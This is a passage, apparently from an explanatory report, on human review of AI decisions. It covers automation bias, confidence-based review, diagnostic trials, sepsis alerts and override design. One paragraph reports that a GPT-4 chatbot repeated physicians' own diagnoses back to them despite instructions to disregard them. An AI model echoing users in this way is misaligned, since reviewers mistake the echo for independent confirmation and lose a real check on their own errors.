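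Those averages imply that people reversed roughly 45% of wrong outputs and 18% of correct ones, assuming they never abandoned an answer that matched the AI's. The error rate would have stayed the same if they had reversed between 13% and 14% of correct outputs. At 18%, it would have risen from 23% to about 26%. Results varied a lot, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

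### Reviewing everything or only uncertain cases

Many systems give a confidence level with each output. An institution can let the high-confidence outputs through and send only the low-confidence ones to a reviewer. The British fraud model uses its risk score in a similar way.

Suppose the system in the earlier example marks 2,000 of its 10,000 outputs as uncertain, and these contain 400 of the 500 errors. If reviewer A checks only those 2,000, A corrects 160 errors and adds 16, which leaves 356 errors. That is 39 fewer than if A checked everything, and A reviews only a fifth as many outputs. Only 1.25% of the other 8,000 outputs are wrong, which is below A's turning point of 2.4%, so if A reviewed them too, A would correct 40 errors and add 79.

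However, selective review misses all 100 confident errors, so the people affected get no human check, even when a person would easily have spotted the mistake. Full review could catch some of these errors, but perhaps only a few. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If reduced effort cut A's detection rate for confident outputs to 10%, full review would catch 10 of the 100 errors.

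The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the gains from selective automation. Agarwal and other co-authors had earlier reached a similar conclusion about radiologists, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that assigning a case either to a person or to the AI was usually better than assigning it to both.

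All of this depends on the system being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If the 500 errors were split evenly between the confident and uncertain groups, selective review would leave about 418 errors and full review would still leave 395. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that confidence levels are accurate, so that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and advises checking this before choosing a cut-off. It also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which overstates the benefit of sending cases to them.

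Even accurate confidence levels offer only a limited guarantee. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any rule for combining predictions that never does worse than the least accurate participant, whatever the setting, must in effect always follow the same participant. The only exception is when another participant is completely certain, and 99% confidence is not enough. An institution therefore needs evidence from its own cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using experts' evaluations of AI answers to decide which answers to release, automating as many as possible while controlling the error rate among them. This limits how many confident errors get through, but the people affected by those errors still get no human review.

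Another option is for a person to judge every case before seeing the AI's output. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given without AI help to simulate a rule under which a second person decides only if the first person and the AI disagree. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also did worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the wrong output in 47% of disagreements, while people who had seen the advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. An institution that is mainly worried about the AI's errors might therefore reject this rule, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

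### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

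Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The second difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For tasks in which people chose between set options, as most reviewers do, it was −0.27.

For reviewers, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people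 reached 81% and the combination 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. They did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. That second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments had tested the AI by itself.

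The update qualifies the earlier findings by reporting better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a fixed division of labour and could not show a reliable gain. The new result is only an association, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular benefits office or hospital. Both analyses also compare performance on measures the researchers chose, which may not count a missed case of sepsis as worse than a false alarm. Gaube and colleagues list three goals for oversight: catching errors, taking over when the system fails, and doing better than either the person or the AI alone. They treat the last as the most demanding. A reviewer can catch errors and still raise the error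 rate by wrongly overriding a larger number of correct decisions.

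## How automation bias weakens review

Automation bias lowers a reviewer's detection rate through two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a nurse escalates a false sepsis alert without reading the chart. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a patient who is getting worse because no alert has appeared. DWP's employees can rarely make an error of omission, because most requests that the fraud model does not flag never reach them.

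### The flight simulation experiment

Research on automation bias grew out of aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer gave pre-programmed prompts and did not use machine learning.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

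Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups faced the same events, so general inattention cannot explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which means they detected about 35% of them. Only one aided student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

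Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about cockpit design. But students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Those with the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. An institution that looked only at total errors would have kept the aid without noticing how poorly people compensated for its failures.

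In an experiment comparing two-person crews with people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This may be because people can check an instruction the system gives, but have nothing to prompt them when it misses a problem. The crews made both kinds of error as often as the people working alone.

### Searching less and seeing the answer first

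Laux and Ruschemeier attribute automation bias to technical, psychological, social and normative factors that can interact. Experiments therefore rarely isolate a single cause, and some of the usual explanations are much better supported than others.

One cause is that people search less for evidence once they have an answer. The students in the flight simulation could check the aid's messages by glancing at gauges on the same screen, and they still missed events. People may also not realize how little they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays and found that they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A reviewer's written reason for accepting an output may therefore be sincere and still cite evidence the reviewer never saw.

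Another cause is anchoring, in which people start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues point out in *Do as AI say* (2021) that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. Software may instead show its answer at the start, and the physician may then look for features that fit it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with a dermatology tool and nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more.

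### Physicians who kept believing a wrong label

Following an AI's output can also change the evidence a reviewer sees. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well for both groups.

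In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' choices helped make the label look right. They treated fewer patients in the "less sensitive" group, so only about 48% of that group would have recovered on average, compared with about 65% of the other. To discover the mistake, they had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups, who had the same 70% chance of recovery.

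In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore zero, but the physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the others. They had treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, so they would have seen about 16 patients recover after treatment in the first and about eight in the second. Vinas and colleagues explain that people tend to see a causal link when treatment and recovery often occur together, even if patients recover just as often without treatment.

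These physicians did not see medical histories, as they would on a ward. They were also not told whether the AI had been validated, so many may have assumed that it was reliable. The experiments show that feedback alone may not correct a reviewer's trust in a bad classification, but they do not measure how often this happens with real patients.

### A good record and rare errors

Reviewers have reason to trust a system with a good record, but that trust leads them to accept its next error. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) set up this situation in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, using BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the AI's suggestions were all correct in a training set of ten. Some of its suggestions for the other 40 were wrong.

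Inexperienced radiologists graded almost 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right but less than 20% when it was wrong, Inside Precision Medicine reported. Very experienced radiologists were less biased, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45.5%. Radiologists with moderate experience were right only 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

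The suggestions were presented as coming from an AI, and the radiologists were not treating patients. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with no suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect help from the correct ones. Every radiologist read the ten cases with accurate suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much that good record added to the effect.

People's stated trust is a poor guide to what they do. The students in the flight simulation thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug. An institution therefore cannot rule out automation bias because a survey finds its staff sceptical.

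When outputs are rarely wrong, even a fully alert reviewer can catch a smaller share of the wrong ones. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should override an output only if the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is correct, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong. This ratio is 4 if 20% of outputs are wrong, 19 if 5% are wrong and 99 if 1% are wrong.

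A reviewer with the same sensitivity as reviewer A, about 2.1, would make the fewest errors by catching about 64% of wrong outputs when 20% of outputs are wrong, 35% when 5% are wrong and only 12% when 1% are wrong. These figures assume that the reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs. A hospital whose detection rate falls after a software upgrade therefore cannot assume that its reviewers have become careless, because the upgrade may have made wrong outputs rarer.

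The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If leaving a wrong output in place does 20 times as much harm as replacing a correct one, the same reviewer should catch about 60% of wrong outputs even when only 1% of outputs are wrong. The reviewer would then also override between 3% and 4% of correct outputs. A reviewer who does not know how the two harms compare may settle on a threshold that minimises the number of errors rather than the total harm.

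### Workload and fear of blame

Heavy workloads probably make automation bias worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Rohan Khera of Yale University and others, who expect "the usual time pressures faced by many clinicians" to compound such errors. Their view is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. In the flight simulation, students who had the aid missed more events, did not find the work easier, and showed no measurable improvement in following the target with the joystick.

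Fear of blame could also discourage overrides. Reviewers who follow a wrong output can blame the system, but if they override a correct one, they can cite only their own judgement. Judges may have a similar incentive to follow a tool that rates a defendant as dangerous.

A competing explanation is that reviewers feel too little responsibility. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes the idea of a "moral buffer", in which people feel less accountable because the automation seems to be in charge. Making reviewers more accountable should lead them to check more if the moral buffer is the main problem, but it could make them more deferential if the main problem is fear of blame.

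Mosier and colleagues found some support for the moral buffer. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply have been more likely to feel accountable. Being accountable for performance also differs from facing a penalty for disagreeing, and the experiments described here did not isolate such a penalty.

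### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects physicians from errors in a chatbot's advice. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critically evaluating AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

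Three physicians scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

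These averages probably understate the loss where the advice was wrong. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points in those three. Some physicians may also have avoided the errors by not asking for advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

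The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so extreme haste is an unlikely explanation. The researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often that version of ChatGPT makes mistakes, but it also cannot show how much harm such advice does in practice.

### Is it automation, or any wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not a bias towards automation. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same mistake in a textbook or hearing it from a colleague. The trial cannot test this objection, because both groups received recommendations from ChatGPT that differed only in accuracy.

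A better test would give physicians identical advice, some of it wrong, and tell one group that it came from an AI and another that it came from a person. If the wrong advice did more harm under the AI label, the extra harm would be specific to automation. A third group, given no advice, would show how much harm the wrong advice did overall.

In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice that came with the X-rays, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice in two of the eight cases.

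Wrong advice made both radiologists and other physicians much less accurate, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. About 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and about 28% rejected it both times. Among the other physicians, the figures were about 42% and 17%. Each person received only two wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the label.

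Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in their earlier experiments with the general public, which did not explicitly describe the classification as coming from an AI. This supports the objection by Zwaan and colleagues that the Qazi trial does not demonstrate a bias specific to automation. But hospitals still have a problem, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong output has missed the error, whatever the psychological cause. A faulty system can also affect more cases than a mistaken colleague usually does, because it can repeat the same mistake to every reviewer.

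The choice of remedy depends on whether any advice can mislead reviewers or only advice from AI. If any advice can, telling reviewers that it came from a person will not protect them, and warnings about AI may not be enough. The institution would have to change when reviewers see the advice, or whether they see it.

### Officials, citizens and stereotypes

The same comparison between algorithms and people gave a different result in public administration. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants could not follow both. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced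 the score and others that human experts had.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Few participants followed the score. They were not significantly more likely in any of the experiments to follow it when it came from an algorithm, and the civil servants were significantly less likely to.

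These results are compatible with those from the flight simulation because the tasks were very different. The school board members made one decision, so they had no time to build trust in the system, and the contrary evidence was in the same table as the score. The experiments therefore tested whether people discount evidence in front of them, not whether they stop looking for it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well.

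The researchers also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch surname for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the teacher go when the surname was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. The difference was statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.04).

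Most of the gap came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. In that group, the shares were 12.9% for the Moroccan surname and 6.2% for the Dutch one. For the algorithm's score, they were 11.6% and 10.6%. The difference between the two gaps was not significant, so the experiment does not show that algorithms reduce selective adherence. It also provides little direct evidence that people apply stereotypes to an algorithm's score in particular.

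The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They let the teacher with the Moroccan surname go in 5.0% of cases and the teacher with the Dutch surname in 8.3%. The researchers surveyed them in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax authorities had used a learning algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families of foreign descent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also acknowledge that participants may have given answers they thought were acceptable, since the survey panel had links to the government.

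### Distrust and alert fatigue

The school board experiments can also illustrate undue distrust. The researchers told participants that the algorithm's score predicted teachers' performance with 95% accuracy. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to follow the score, but about 80% of the citizens who saw it, and 89% of the civil servants who did, instead chose the teacher whose written evaluation was worst. Because the teachers were invented, no choice can be shown to be right or wrong, so the experiments measure how often people defer to the algorithm but not how often they detect its errors.

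The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues showed that people often reject good advice in tasks with known answers. Such distrust raises the false override rate, and the same reviewer can distrust good advice in one case and defer too much in the next.

People with alert fatigue pay less attention to alerts because they receive so many or because the alerts are often irrelevant. This can happen even when a system is rarely wrong about any one patient. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the software detects 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 64 of the other 980, its false alarm rate is only about 6.5%, but 64 of its 80 alerts are false. A nurse soon learns that most alerts are false and may start to dismiss them without reading the reasons, no longer distinguishing the 16 true alerts from the rest.

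Alert fatigue and automation bias can affect the same nurse on the same shift. The nurse may dismiss a true alert because the last four were false, and may also overlook one of the four septic patients without an alert because they rely on the software to flag sepsis. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also leave more septic patients for the nurse to notice unaided.

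## How case review and override controls are designed

Training removes only part of automation bias, so institutions also have to design the review well. They must decide which cases reach reviewers, what reviewers see and when, how much time they have, what happens if nobody acts, what an override requires and who may make one. Randomised trials, mostly using written cases, have tested what reviewers see and when. The evidence on the other choices is more indirect, so institutions have to rely more on reasoning.

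### Which cases reach a reviewer

An institution can send reviewers every output, only the uncertain ones, or a random sample. The best test so far is the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which favoured sending reviewers only the uncertain cases. That policy depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. A new system has no local record to show this, so an institution may want to start by reviewing every case and cut back later.

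WellSpan Health, an American hospital group, has a person review every interaction its AI assistant has with patients before giving the assistant more autonomy, according to *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) by the American Hospital Association (AHA). The assistant handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. If each call took two minutes to check, reviewing a month's calls would take about 4,700 hours, the work of nearly 30 full-time staff.

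Letting reviewers choose their own cases takes fewer resources but is riskier. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants preferred to focus on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The workshops explored preferences and did not measure how many errors participants caught, but important errors seem unlikely to turn up in easy cases.

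The institution can set up the review queue to send reviewers cases close to a cut-off and the kinds of cases the system has got wrong before. It should also include a random sample of the remaining cases, which can reveal weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet.

### What evidence the reviewer sees

Reviewers can catch an error only if they can find the evidence against it, and an AI-written summary may leave that evidence out. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one GPT-4o tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search policy documents about applicants' countries. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, warns that both tools generate new text and can omit facts relevant to a caseworker's decision. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office said AI could save up to an hour per case without compromising the quality of decisions.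 But if caseworkers save time by not reading the interview transcript, they can't notice what the summary left out.

A false summary can also look ordinary. Rob Allen, who runs the hospital group Intermountain Health, told the AHA meeting about a tool that misread a nurse's note. The note recorded that housekeeping had turned over a room, but the tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect an error. A safer screen would link each statement to the passage it came from, so the doctor could check it in seconds.

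### Explanations that failed to help

Designers often add an explanation of the AI's output, hoping reviewers will notice bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from an AI they had deliberately biased. One biased version tended to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index.

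Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI, the drop was 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, even though the highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis and could have warned the clinicians.

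Explanations can make the problem worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation may simply make an answer sound more convincing. Judging one also takes expertise, and a reviewer who cannot tell that a diagnosis is wrong may also miss the errors in the reasons given for it.

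An explanation is more useful when it makes a claim the reviewer can check against the file. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a physician noticed that the AI had reported a fever when the case notes recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual American definition of a fever. The physician needed only the original reading to spot this and did not need to know how the AI worked. This is one incident, however, and the trial did not compare physicians who saw the AI's reasons with physicians who did not.

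### Warnings about a particular output

Another approach is to tell reviewers how far they should trust each output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026. The trial involved 72 physicians who, according to its registry entry, were registered in Pakistan and had at least 10 hours of training in using a chatbot. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

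One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a "nudge" with two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which gave physicians a general idea of what to expect. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and as a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, errors in three of six cases lowered scores by 14.0 points. The nudge may therefore recover a substantial part of the loss, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are not directly comparable.

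The result is a score for reasoning, so it does not show how many planted errors the physicians caught. It also cannot show which part of the nudge helped, because the same physicians saw both parts. The traffic light is itself an AI output, so if the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light may turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make the physician more confident in it.

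Half of the cases in the trial contained errors, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate in live use. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a light that turned red for eight of those and for 5% of the correct ones would give about 58 red warnings, 50 of them false. Physicians might soon learn to ignore the light, just as nurses learn to ignore sepsis alerts.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

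Whether reviewers see the evidence or the AI's output first may also matter, because an early answer can anchor their judgement. Everett and colleagues compared two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own. The other group first diagnosed the case using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could list its agreements and disagreements with the physician and criticise each diagnosis.

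| How physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Own diagnosis first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI beat ordinary resources. The three-point gap between them was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. The group that saw the AI first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient.

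That finding does not show that seeing the AI first helps people catch errors. The AI usually outperformed physicians working without it, so physicians would generally have gained by deferring to it. The researchers did not plant errors or report error detection rates for the two orders. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% when physicians changed their answers after seeing the AI. Yet about 97% of the physicians said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

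The trial also found that when physicians diagnosed first and pasted their answers into the chatbot, it tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The physician may take this agreement as independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the physician's own answers. The simplest remedy is to run the AI before the reviewer answers, or without access to the answer, and keep its output hidden until the reviewer has finished.

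Two other experiments tested what happens when people must give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a higher threshold for agreeing with the AI than a better ability to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Recording the answer did not lengthen the task.

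Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an institution that chooses a design by staff preference may pick a less protective one.

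Requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's output makes most sense when following a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one. When the two mistakes do equal harm and the system is much more accurate than its reviewers, this requirement may lead them to reject too much good advice. It also depends on people following the procedure. Six of the 43 physicians whom Everett and colleagues asked to diagnose first did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Software can enforce the order by withholding the output until the reviewer has saved an answer.

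### Time and defaults

None of these trials compared different time limits, so they don't show how many minutes a review needs. As a rough guide, physicians in the workflow trial took an average of 10 to 12 minutes per written case, with all the facts already in front of them. Those who saw the AI first were about a minute faster, but that difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

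An institution can check whether its reviewers have enough time for their caseload. If a proper review takes 10 minutes and an official has five hours a day for reviews, that official can review 30 cases a day. If a manager assigns 90, the official has just over three minutes for each, regardless of the guidance. The institution can then hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, or accept quicker and probably worse reviews.

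The default determines what happens when that time runs out. Requiring approval or allowing a veto sets the default for the person affected, but a screen can also set a default for the reviewer. If "accept" is already selected, a tired official can agree without making a choice. In the workflow trial, physicians who diagnosed first had to choose between revising and keeping their answers, so neither was the default. The trial did not test that feature separately, but it is easy to copy.

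### Unequal effort in a British immigration tool

A system can allow overrides but discourage them by making them more work. Privacy International, a campaign group, found an example in IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), a Home Office tool that recommends which immigration cases staff should act on next. IPIC applies fixed rules, and the Home Office says it "is not trained", so it is rule-based automation rather than machine learning.

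Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. The group argues that targets and backlogs make it tempting to approve recommendations without much thought.

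The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over how much documentation the department had to release. The Home Office says IPIC only makes recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff must still enter it in a separate casework system. The department also checks a random sample of data from each rule or feature every year. The department says IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, while Privacy International says training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations.

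The reply answers part of the criticism, because having no acceptance targets removes one source of pressure and the separate entry gives staff another chance to stop. But officials who have already accepted a recommendation may treat that entry as clerical work, and an annual check of the rules does not show whether staff reject the right cases. The information commissioner accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but he was ruling on the release of documents and did not test how officials use it. Privacy International (2025) complained to the regulator in August that migrants appeared to lack adequate human review.

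None of this shows how much having to write a reason changes officials' choices, but the time it takes could lead an official who is behind schedule to accept recommendations that deserve rejection. Suppose 12 of the 60 recommendations an official receives each day deserve rejection. If accepting a recommendation takes 10 seconds and explaining a rejection takes three minutes, rejecting all 12 takes 34 minutes longer than accepting them.

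The extra work of writing reasons acts like a higher threshold for overriding. Suppose it lowers reviewer A's detection rate from 40% to 25%. If A can still distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones equally well, A's false override rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%. Among 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, total errors after review rise only from 395 to about 404. But if leaving a wrong output in place does 20 times as much harm as replacing a correct one, total harm rises by nearly a quarter.

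A written reason can deter careless overrides and help others learn from good ones. An institution can keep these benefits by asking for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation, which takes a few seconds if the reviewer chooses from a list. It could also ask for a fuller explanation in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections, so that neither choice is reliably quicker.

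### When a nurse can dismiss an alert

Staff need the authority to use an override control, as well as access to it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for someone who can override the hospital's AI scheduling system and finds no one. Susan is a fictional composite, so her story cannot show how often this happens. The report also draws on focus groups with nurses and examines real products for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

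Overriding these tools requires different kinds of authority. A nurse may know that a monitoring alert is false, but usually only a manager can find someone else to cover a shift. A hospital that gives nurses "the right to override AI" without naming the decision and the person who can carry it out may leave them in Susan's position.

Two Californian hospitals divide authority over sepsis alerts between nurses and doctors in different ways. At San Diego, a nurse can dismiss an alert, which mutes further ones, without asking a doctor. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), a nurse at UC Davis Medical Center described a stricter arrangement. An alert flagged her patient for sepsis, but she thought his leukaemia explained the blood results. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong,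 so she drew blood for tests. The alert turned out to be false.

That is one nurse's account, but it shows how a rule can make following the system the safer choice for staff. The nurse risked punishment for a mistaken override, while the needless test mostly affected the patient. Still, missing a case of sepsis can do far more harm than a false alarm, so requiring a doctor's opinion before a nurse dismisses an alert may be worth the delay.

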